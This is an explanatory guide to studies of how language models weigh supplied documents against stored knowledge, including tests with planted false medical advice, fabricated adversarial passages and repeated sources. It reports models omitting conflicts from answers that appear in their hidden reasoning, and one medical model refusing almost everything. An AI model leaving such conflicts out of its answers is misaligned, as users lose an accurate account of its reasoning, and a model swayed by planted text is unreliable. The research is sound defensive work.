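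Later evidence mostly agrees. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In every model, a fluent passage elaborating a false claim made the false answer more probable than a single false sentence did. But in one older family of models, a paragraph about plant cells placed between the false sentence and the question could have a similar effect, and in one model it raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In that family, at least, a fluent passage may work partly through its length, not only its content. The plant cell paragraph had inconsistent effects in other families.

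Real documents are more like the passages ChatGPT wrote than the ones with swapped names. When a newspaper gets a date wrong, the rest of the article usually matches the error.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) falls between these results. The researchers collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real page that answered it. They then altered the answer on the page by graded amounts and gave the page to six models. When a model had answered correctly without the page and was then given a wrong one, it switched to the page's answer between 31% (Claude Opus) and 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. The rate for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, was 61%.

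Models repeated small errors in the page more often than large ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page. It still answered 20 mg when the page gave 3 mg or 300 mg, but it answered 45 mg when the page gave 45 mg. A model may therefore reject a dose with a misplaced decimal point and still repeat a wrong dose that looks reasonable. The higher the probability a model had assigned to its own answer, the less often it switched to the page's answer.

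### Five models and one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model is given one document, and how well the document is written matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also in the context, and the result depends on how well the model learned the fact. In the third, the task determines which source the model should follow.

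Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film, ranked by how many people read the Wikipedia page on the subject. The models first answered each question without a document, then received it again after a single sentence that flatly stated a randomly chosen wrong answer of the same kind. For an obscure film directed by Gus Trikonis, for example, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

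Another condition used a conversation with the question in the first message, then the model's own earlier answer, then a second message that introduced the false sentence and repeated the question. In a later test on 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed the false sentence when shown alone | After stating its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
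|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When its own answer wasn't in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence almost every time, even for famous subjects. When its answer was included, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the most obscure facts but 71.7% of the best known. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama, but hardly changed for Gemini. In a statistical model of the results, multiplying page views by about 2.7 cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the language model.

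(The paper's own discussion says that GPT-5.5 followed the document 94.6% of the time for well-known facts. Its results give that figure for the obscure ones. A model that drafted from the discussion alone would pass the slip on with a correct citation.)

The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence practically every time. When it asked them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it, although the sentence was still in their input. DeepSeek and Llama, whose weights anyone can download, complied with that instruction much less.

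These rates are hard to apply to ordinary drafting. A prompt that states who directed a film and then asks who directed it looks like a reading exercise, and the user may well want the answer stated in the prompt. Some of the near-100% rates may therefore come from models treating the prompt as such an exercise. The false answers were also random, and a few were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A program scored the replies by searching for matching names, which can miss short surnames and may misread a reply that mentions both the true and the false answer.

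Another problem is that the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so they often had no correct answer to give up. This probably matters little for the commercial models. In a version of the test that quoted the model's earlier answer back to it in a single message, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time even when that answer was right, and Claude did so 93.2% of the time. But Llama gave up its correct answers much less often than its wrong ones (56.6% against 83.0%).

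Two of the conditions changed more than one thing. The second message in the conversation opened with a statement that a new source disagreed, so either that statement or the model's own answer could have caused the fall from 99% to 85%. The prompt to use the model's own knowledge also included a warning about errors. Nobody has separated the two effects in either condition.

An instruction to answer from stored knowledge works less well when the document is longer or more plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models full passages and multiple-choice questions, and told them to answer from their own knowledge alone. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that answer implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages came from existing collections of questions with more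 than one acceptable answer, so answers that GPT-5.2 took from them broke the instruction but were not necessarily false. When the prompt instead allowed only the passage, every model still did worse on passages that contradicted its stored knowledge.

### Conflicts that the answer does not mention

An author can deal with a conflict if the model reports it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often models do this. The researchers started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which removes most of the doubt about whether the models knew the facts. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most tempting wrong answer to each question. The researchers also used two older sets of conflicting passages.

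On most of the material, the models chose the article's answer more often than their own. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the answers mentioned one. The psychology articles misled the models most, and the models flagged conflicts in them least, so a model may be least likely to mention the conflicts an author most needs to know about.

Luo and colleagues also examined the reasoning trace, the text that a model generates before its answer and that chat programs often hide. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in the trace than in the justification they gave the user, so some answers left out a conflict that appeared in the trace. The trace is worth reading for important claims if the program lets an author open it.

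For every model, answers that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct option. This correlation does not prove that asking models to flag conflicts would make their answers more accurate. Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged the conflict but still chose the article's answer.

The team then put the false material in realistic requests, from updating a personal blog to drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused the high-stakes tasks. Either response at least alerts the writer, provided GPT-5.4 points out the correction.

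### Context heads and memory heads

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Sun and colleagues describe work from 2024 that found that some heads specialise in information from the context and others in stored knowledge. In the Harwick case, context heads would carry "March" from the paragraph to the place in the draft where the date goes, memory heads would make "May" more likely, and the stronger influence would determine which month the model wrote.

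Researchers have tried to control the outcome by switching off or altering particular attention heads. This would let developers make a model rely more or less on its documents if the heads kept their roles, but apparently they do not. Fouilhé and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Li and others found context heads and memory heads exchanging roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The effects of intervening on several heads also did not simply add up.

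The 2026 experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues found similar instability in the models' answers, though they did not test individual heads. They used prompts such as one stating that London is the capital of Poland. Changing only the wording of the question, from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course", shifted one model's reliance on stored knowledge by as much as 95 percentage points. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On average, it lowered reliance on stored knowledge by about 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by about 21 in one version of Ministral.

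The models tested were smaller than those most writers use, and the prompts were very short. Still, a writer who changes models or rewords a standard prompt cannot assume that the new combination will treat documents as the old one did. A quick test is to change one well-known date in an accurate document, ask for a draft, and check which date the draft uses and whether the model flags the discrepancy.

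### False advice in hospital notes

A larger study, published by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used documents closer to those that people give models at work. The team tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to a *Lancet* commentary republished in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai in New York, where Omar's team works, gives smaller figures of nine models and more than a million prompts.

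For *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The team also collected 140 pieces of health misinformation from online forums and wrote short clinical scenarios. Each case appeared once with a neutral prompt and again with ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's authority.

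| Material and wording | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Hospital notes, neutral prompt | 46.1% |
| Forum posts, neutral prompt | 8.9% |
| All material, neutral prompt | about 32% |
| All material, with a senior doctor's endorsement | about 35% |
| All material, with a warning about ignoring the advice | about 34% |
| All material, with the claim that many people agree | about 12% |

The rates by document type come from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, and those for the doctor's endorsement and the warning from Science-Based Medicine. Dennstädt concludes that the wording of a claim often matters more to a model than whether it is medically sound. The numbers support this less strongly than they seem to, because the team's method shows that the notes and the forum posts contained different false claims, although Science-Based Medicine writes that they were the same. The physicians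 invented recommendations for the notes, while the posts contained rumours already in circulation, which models may have seen debunked in training. Some of the gap between 46% and 9% may therefore come from the claims rather than the formal style.

The comparison between phrasings is better controlled because it used the same cases. A senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance by only about three points, so rewording a source to sound less authoritative would be a weak defence. Claiming that many people agreed lowered acceptance by about 20 points, perhaps because models have learned to associate that kind of argument with misinformation.

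The neutral prompt asked the model to look for medically incorrect information. A model summarizing a discharge note has no such instruction, so it may accept even more false claims, though the study did not measure this. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, accepted more than 60%. Models trained further on medical text usually did worse than general-purpose ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

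Each model in the test had to accept or reject a claim, and each case contained only one false element, so the rates do not transfer directly to a long document with several mistakes. GPT-4o is also two years old. But the models did worst with formal documents, such as official notes and reports, which are also the ones that writers check least.

### Asking the model before showing the source

Showing a model the document first can keep its stored knowledge out of its answers. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier research in which, in more than 60% of cases, even an irrelevant passage caused models to drop answers they had given correctly without it. To use stored knowledge as a check, an author should therefore ask for it in a fresh conversation before pasting in the document.

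For the Harwick paragraph, the author would first ask the model when the tram opened, allowing it to say that it does not know. The author would then give the same model the paragraph, ask again and personally compare the two answers. Relying on the model to settle the difference would be a mistake, since Claude and GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer about 85% of the time after giving their own. The first answer gives the author a disagreement to look into.

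The cost depends on how well the model knows the subject. Suppose a document contains 100 factual statements, of which 95 are true, and the model can answer 60 of the corresponding questions correctly. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the answers will differ like this:

| | Statements |
|---|---|
| The document is right and the model is wrong | 38 |
| The document is wrong and the model is right | 3 |
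| Both are wrong, in different ways | 2 |

Checking all 43 disagreements would expose all five errors in the document, but replacing the document's answer with the model's each time would correct three errors and introduce 38. On a famous subject, the model might get 95 answers right and disagree with the document only about ten times, and about half of those disagreements would come from errors in the document. The method is therefore most useful for well-known facts and a poor use of time for an obscure tram line, where the model's first answer would probably be a guess.

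Agreement proves less than disagreement. If the model learned the date from a page with the same mistake, its first answer will match the document, and nothing will look wrong. (A later section covers checking a claim against independent evidence.)

Wu and colleagues tried an automatic version for developers who can see how probable a model's answers are. Their program generated one answer with the document and one without it, then kept whichever was more probable relative to the usual range for answers of its kind. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from keeping a wrong stored answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test contained far more wrong documents than a normal collection does, so in ordinary use the program would have fewer errors to prevent and more chances to reject a correct document.

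### Saying whether the source may be doubted

The prompt can also tell the model how to treat the document. Wu and colleagues tested three versions on GPT-4. The strict prompt required complete adherence to the document, the standard one asked the model to use it, and the loose one told the model to consider it but apply reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed the document less often with the loose prompt than with the strict one, especially when it was confident of its own answer beforehand.

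Loosening the prompt does the most harm when the model is out of date. The six models in *ClashEval* answered 6% to 11% of questions about recent news correctly from stored knowledge, and 91% to 97% when given a correct article. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina, who were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. If a model's training ended before that final, its stored knowledge still has Argentina as champions, so an article about Spain's victory looks like an error. A prompt that encourages the model to trust its own knowledge could then lead it to name Argentina as champions in the draft.

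For recent events, unpublished material and a company's own files, the author should tell the model to use only the document provided, and should check it separately. The model will repeat the document's errors, but the author can at least trace them to a page. The same instruction suits a summary, where readers want to know what the document contains, including its mistakes.

For settled, well-known facts, it makes sense to have the model check the document against its training. It is safest to ask for comments rather than corrections, because a model that changes the text may replace a correct new fact with an old one, and the sentence will then no longer match its cited source. The prompt could tell the model to keep the document's version in the text, mark any statement that conflicts with its training, and give the answer its training suggests. The prompt should also include the document's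 date, so that a newer fact does not look like a mistake.

None of these studies tested that exact instruction. The nearest evidence is that models mentioned only about a third of conflicts without being asked, and that they respond strongly to wording. An author can try the instruction on a document with a few deliberate errors before relying on it. Even if the model marks only a few statements, the rest may still contain errors, particularly in an obscure subject, where the model has little stored knowledge to compare with the page.

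## Giving a model sources that disagree

Suppose the author adds a second document about the Harwick tram, a notice from the city's transport office that gives the opening date as May 2019. The context now contains two opening dates, one in March and one in May.

Conflicts like this are common even when the question is simple. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Liu, Ning and colleagues ran 1,510 unambiguous factual questions through Google and had trained annotators read up to ten results for each. For about a quarter of the questions, the results contained more than one answer. The figure is rough, because any difference between two answers counted as a conflict and only one annotator read each set of results.

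### Source labels

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the type of source determines which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. They used invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not rely on stored knowledge. The two tables in each of the 7,440 pairs described the same subject but differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account, then asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) which value was right. They presented every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first table would not be mistaken for trust in its source.

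They measure a model's preference for one source over another by how much an answer's probability changes when source labels are added. Suppose that, without labels, a model gives May a probability of 55% and March 45%. When May is labelled as coming from the transport office and March from a social media account, the probability of May rises to 80%. The model's preference for the office over the account is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. Subtracting the 55 removes any leaning towards May that has nothing to do with the source. A result of zero would mean that the labels made no difference, and a negative result would mean that they moved the model towards the account's answer.

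On average across all the pairs, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both agencies and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. They preferred a table with any source to one marked as having no source.

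This ranking is a reasonable default, but the models had little to base it on. None of the newspapers existed, so the models were responding only to names that sounded like a newspaper's, and fake news sites use such names too. Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict its choices. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the models' earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

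### Repetition

The ranking broke down when the weaker source appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against the social media version, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
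| One table with two accounts named above it | 6.2 points |

In the Harwick example, a second copy of the March table might cut the probability of May from 80% to 45%, which would lower the preference for the transport office from plus 25 to minus 10. With either kind of double table, every model ended up favouring the social media version.

The models hardly distinguished between a second account agreeing with the first, which is at least possible evidence, and one account repeating itself, which is none. They responded mostly to the repeated text. They gave little weight to two accounts named above a single table, although that contains the same information as two tables from two accounts.

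Real documents rarely repeat each other word for word. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested the effect of paraphrases using GroupQA, which contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web passages that argue for one side or the other. One question asks whether the diamond industry helps the economies of mining regions. Four models first answered without documents. Then, on a sample of 200 questions, they received an increasing number of passages against their answer, up to ten. These were either distinct passages or GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single passage.

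| Model | Changed its answer after distinct passages | Changed its answer after paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 (a light version) | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Distinct passages persuaded Llama more than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of passages grew. The source material may explain part of this gap. The average question has fewer than five passages on each side, so the distinct ones may have run out sooner. Many were also weak; one passage counted as evidence against the diamond industry is a bibliography entry. It is safer to conclude that rewrites of one argument can persuade a model at least as well as the mix of separate pages a search usually finds.

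For example, a folder might contain a press release from a tram operator saying that the line has cut car traffic by a fifth, eight rewrites of it by local news sites, and one audit by the city that found no measurable change. The rewrites add almost no evidence for the operator's claim (a later section explains why), but because of them the claim appears nine times in the model's input. The audit has the advantage of an official label, but in the experiment with the tables a single extra copy was enough to cancel that advantage.

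The simplest precaution is to keep the original release and delete the rewrites. If it matters that many outlets carried the story, the writer can list them at the top of the release, since naming extra sources above one table had only a small effect. Two reports by people who each saw the event should stay separate, because merging them would make the model undercount real support. The audit must also stay in the folder. When Naphade started with one passage on each side, it took more evidence to change the models' answers, and paraphrases became somewhat less persuasive, though they sometimes still swayed the smaller models more than distinct passages did.

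### Order, stored answers and leading questions

The order of the documents matters much less. In Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B was about 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting it came first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between the two orders when GPT-4.1 received one sound and one false health document. If anything, the sound document was slightly more effective when it came second. An author need not look for the best order, but can repeat an important request with the documents reversed. If the answer changes, the content of the documents did not settle it.

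Stored knowledge has a stronger effect. When Naphade's models received the ordinary mixture of passages for each question, they changed their original yes-or-no answer in only 10% to 22% of cases, far less often than when every passage opposed it. Larger models generally changed their answers less often than small ones. Liu and colleagues cite similar results from Xie and colleagues, whose models tended to favour their stored answer when the context supported both that answer and a false one. When sources conflict about a famous fact, a model will therefore often give the answer it learned in training, which is a problem if the fact has changed since. Labels and repetition probably matter more when the subject is an obscure tram line.

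The wording of the request also affects the answer. Amirshahi and colleagues asked some health questions neutrally and others in a way that assumed the wrong answer, for example by saying that the user's doctor had recommended a useless treatment. On general health questions without any documents, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the neutral versions correctly and 66.7% of the misleading ones. An author who asks a model to "explain how the tram cut traffic" already assumes that the operator is right and the audit is wrong.

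### When documents did worse than none

People add documents to make a draft more accurate. Several experiments have found mixtures that do the opposite.

The health study used 49 questions about treatments, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other conditions. Human assessors had marked real web pages as helpful or harmful. The researchers also used false documents that a language model had generated, and the most damaging came from a model that received just the question and the wrong answer to argue for. With neutral questions and one document at a time, GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer this often:

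| Document in the context | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| False document written to order | 4.4% | 19.2% |

GPT-5 did little better on the general questions, with 43.4% for harmful pages and 2.6% for the documents written to order. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that the models resisted COVID-19 misinformation better because developers had focused more on it. If so, the models would be less resistant to misinformation on general topics such as duct tape for warts.

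Adding a helpful page to a false document restored only part of GPT-4.1's accuracy. On general health questions whose wording favoured the correct answer, the model scored 92.5% with no documents and 1.7% with a false document written for the purpose. With both the false document and a helpful page, it scored 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on which came first, still less than half its score with no documents.

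The balance of a larger set of passages had an even larger effect. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1's accuracy was close to 100%. With eight passages from documents written to order and two helpful ones, it fell to about 4%, even when the question favoured the right answer. The larger group always came first, so position may have contributed. Automatic ranking did not restore the balance, since false documents written by models made up about 77% of the general health collection but 94% of the passages ranked in the top ten.

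Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used real Reddit posts rather than text written for an experiment. They collected posts about 2,648 statements by American presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Eight models judged whether each statement was true, first without any posts and then with those that a search tool ranked highest. The prompts included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong.

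| Model | No posts | One post | Five posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did worse with the posts than without them. The losses from ordinary search were often small, and the collection was unusually poor, with 72% of the posts irrelevant to the statement they accompanied. The last column needs careful reading because the researchers chose its "misleading" posts for having led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, but those posts also misled models from other companies. *Worse than Zero-shot?* is evidence against searching a discussion forum to check political claims, and weaker evidence about searching in general.

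A smaller experiment gradually replaced sound passages with false ones. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) chose 100 questions about common misconceptions, of which GPT-4o answered 74 correctly without documents. When it answered again from three Wikipedia passages, it got 28 of those 74 wrong. Replacing one, two or all three passages with false ones raised that number to 31, 34 and 42. In one case, a model that had correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion answered 97 billion when two of the three passages were false.

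Surprisingly, the model made 28 errors even when none of the passages was false. A program had picked the Wikipedia passages by matching words, so many may have been on topic without answering the question. If so, irrelevant text caused more errors here than the first false passage, which added three.

Accurate passages do not always offset a false one, even when they help on their own. In *CrAM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models four relevant Wikipedia passages, then added one false news-style article. Llama 3 8B answered 55.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no documents, 64.3% with the four passages and 36.8% with the false article added. In five of six combinations of model and question set, accuracy was lower with all five documents than with none. In the exception, the model answered only 7.2% of the questions correctly without documents, so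 its accuracy had little room to fall.

That exception suggests that documents are most likely to make a draft worse when the model already knows the subject and one of them argues directly for a wrong answer, and most likely to help when the subject is recent, private or obscure and the model would otherwise guess. For a well-known topic, a few pages the author has read are better than a large folder of unchecked documents.

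### Training a model to discount copies

Developers can try to correct the weighting inside the model. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to ignore repetition. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student. Each training example had two versions. In one, the two conflicting tables appeared once each, and in the other, one of the tables appeared twice. The training minimised this quantity:

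*0.2 × D(teacher without the repeat, student without the repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without the repeat, student with the repeat)*

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term penalises the student whenever the repeated table changes its answer. The smaller term keeps the student's answers to ordinary pairs close to the teacher's, so that it keeps the original ranking of sources. The student learns that an extra copy should make no difference, but not which value is correct.

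The team trained the model with newspapers and individuals as sources and tested it with government agencies and social media accounts, using a prompt that also asked it to consider its sources. When a social media account repeated its version against a government agency's, the model's preference shifted by 7.2 points, down from 33.2. When an unattributed table appeared twice, the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the model's basic preference for the agency over an unattributed table also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

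These improvements are large, but they were measured in a single small model and with exact copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well in their setting. Training would be more valuable for rewritten articles, which are harder for a program to recognise, but the researchers did not test those. Without training, telling models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect less, and usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

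### Scaling attention by credibility

CrAM, short for Credibility-aware Attention Modification, changes how much a model draws on each document while it generates the answer. It works through the model's attention heads, each of which gives every earlier word a weight. Words with larger weights have more influence on the head's output.

The method has four steps:

1. A scorer gives each document a credibility score. The system converts the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.
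2. On 100 practice questions, each with one false document, the system hides that document from one head at a time and records how much the probability of the wrong answer drops.
3. It ranks the heads by that drop and uses another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to adjust.
4. For a new question, it multiplies the weights in those heads by each document's converted score, then rescales them so that they add up to one.

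The conversion in the first step gives the lowest-scoring document a 0, so the chosen heads ignore it even if it is sound. If four documents score 10 and a false one scores 1, the converted scores are 1 and 0, and the heads ignore the false document. But if three good documents score 9, 8 and 7, the converted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the heads ignore the third good document.

Adjusting every head instead of only the selected ones cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the trivia questions from 64.4% to 51.5%, so the selection is essential. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so someone using a commercial chatbot cannot apply it.

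### Building an answer from reliable statements

A single score for a whole document is too crude when the document is mostly right but contains one false sentence. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual statements instead. It is for questions that require several linked facts, where an early error can make all the later steps wrong.

Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks each document into triples, short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harwick tram, opened in, May 2019). A second model checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation is plausible, then gives the triple a credibility score from 0 to 10.

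When a question arrives, the system computes the reliability of each triple:

*reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility*

Relevance measures how closely the triple's meaning matches the question, and α sets the balance between relevance and credibility. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5. A false triple that closely matches the question might have a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, which gives a reliability of 0.55. A true triple with a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.9 would have a reliability of 0.80 and rank higher.

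A third model looks at the most reliable triples and either picks one to begin a chain of reasoning or decides that the chain is complete. The system adds the chosen triple to the question, recalculates the relevance of the others and repeats the process, following several promising chains at once. The final model writes its answer from the chains that remain.

### When the credibility scores are wrong

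Both methods depend on scores for the source documents. In the "ideal" tests, the researchers gave the false documents low scores, knowing which they were because they had planted them. In the more realistic tests, a language model read and scored the material; *CrAM* used GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama 3 8B with one false document in the context. The two halves of the table are not comparable with each other because Deng and colleagues used trivia questions, while Jiang and colleagues used questions that require several facts.

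| Use of the scores | Deng: ideal scores | Deng: model's scores | Jiang: ideal scores | Jiang: model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 36.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| State them in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Delete low-scoring documents | 64.3% | 57.7% | 49.9% | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG | not tested | not tested | 53.4% | 40.3% |

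(The ideal figures for deletion are those for the sound documents alone, because perfect scores would remove exactly the false one.)

In Deng and colleagues' test, CrAM did no better than deleting the false document when the scores were perfect. It did better only when they were imperfect, because a wrongly marked document could still contribute. In Jiang and colleagues' test, however, CrAM fell 17 points with a model's scores and did worse than deletion. ReliableRAG remained ahead, but by less than two points on these questions and by about four to seven on the two other sets. It also scored well below the 49.9% that the same model achieved from the sound documents alone. Most of the benefit came from good scores rather than the choice of method.

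A model's scores are also least trustworthy where an author needs them most. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the scoring model rates a statement by whether it seems authentic, without looking it up. It may well give a low score to the claim that Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but it has no basis for scoring May above March in a statement about an obscure tram. It may also give a low score to a true report of a recent event. If the two credibility scores in the reliability example were swapped, the false triple would get 0.90 and the true one 0.45, and the method would base its answer on the false one.

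Scoring by website did not help either. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the search results from trusted sites, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 67.3 to 62.0 across all questions, and fell slightly even on those with conflicting results. An author who has screened the documents can give the model better information than any of these scorers by deleting the ones that failed and adding a line above each of the rest that states who wrote it, when, and what the writer was in a position to know.

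### Pick, report or abstain

An author can tell the model to choose the best-supported answer, to report the disagreement or to leave the point open. For the tram's opening date, the results might look like this:

| Instruction | Sentence in the draft | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best-supported answer | The tram opened in May 2019. | Copies outvote a better source, and nobody sees that there was a conflict |
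| Report the disagreement | The transport office dates the opening to May 2019, while a newspaper gives March. | A careless error gets the same standing as an official record |
| Abstain | The tram opened in the first half of 2019. | The draft loses a fact that one more check could have settled |

No experiment described here compared all three on the same documents, but there is some evidence about each.

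Telling a model how to choose between conflicting sources has done little good. Liu and colleagues instructed three models to go with the majority when search results conflicted. The share of exactly correct answers rose by about two percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 and fell by about two for GPT-4o-mini. The test had roughly 200 conflicting questions, so each change amounts to four or five answers. Only 29% of those questions had an answer that at least half of the results supported. Asking models to judge quality instead may not work much better. Yigit-Sert told the models to choose the most reliable information, and GPT-4o still gave up nearly half of its correct answers when two of the three passages were false.

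These models are now old, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. Even so, the instruction "pick the best-supported answer" leaves what counts as support up to the model. A specific rule, such as "for dates and figures, follow the transport office", avoids this by naming the source to use.

Models seem better at finding a disagreement than at settling it. The models Naphade tested detected the conflict between passages at least 89.8% of the time and correctly identified which side each passage took at least 76.2% of the time. Up to a quarter of the attributions could therefore be wrong, so the author has to check them against the documents. The author also has to ask for disagreements explicitly, because Luo and colleagues found that models otherwise leave most conflicts unmentioned. Asking the model which document swayed it is less useful. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage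 would most affect its answer if removed, it named the right one for 26% of the questions.

Telling a model that it may abstain has little effect by itself. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their questions about invented facts. It was the only sensible choice when the tables had no source labels, yet nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. Three of those nine gave it 1% or less, while one version of Qwen gave it 59%. An author who wants a model to leave disputed points open should therefore name those points or give the model a test to apply, such as "omit any figure on which two documents differ".

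The evidence favours having the model list every point on which the documents differ before it writes the draft. The list gives each document's name, date and exact words, and the author decides how to handle each point. Some disagreements, such as the one between the operator and the auditors about traffic, will need a sentence in the text because readers should know about them. Others, like the opening date, are probably just mistakes, and the author can settle them with one more source and give the model a single answer to use. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the list will miss some conflicts, but listing disagreements is the part of the work that the model does best.

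## Writing from slanted sources without passing on the slant

A slanted text may contain no factual errors, such as a wrong date, for an author to correct. The newspaper paragraph about the Harwick tram accurately reports the delay and the tax dispute but leaves out that the project came in under budget.

A fact-checker who tests a draft's statements one at a time will pass the statements about the delay and the tax dispute. The fact-checker will miss the absent budget figure, because the draft has no sentence about it, and will also miss the hint that the dispute was connected to the delay, because that comes from placing the two statements side by side. Someone can see the slant only by comparing the draft with another account of the same events.

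### PoliFrameQA

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* introduces PoliFrameQA, a test built on left, center and right coverage of the same news stories. The articles come from AllSides, an American site that rates the political leaning of news outlets and groups their coverage by story. GPT-4o-mini wrote one question for each group of three articles, and the test includes only the 1,907 questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as answerable from each article alone. If an answer relies mostly on one side's facts, it does so even though the other articles also had enough information to answer the question.

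GPT-4o-mini then answered each question from one article at a time, and another model split the answers into about 71,400 atomic facts, short statements that can be checked one by one. About 47,000 of them appeared on more than one side. For each of the rest, an automatic detector judged whether including it might sway a reader, given what the other two sides had written. It labelled about 5,200 as biased and 19,200 as neutral.

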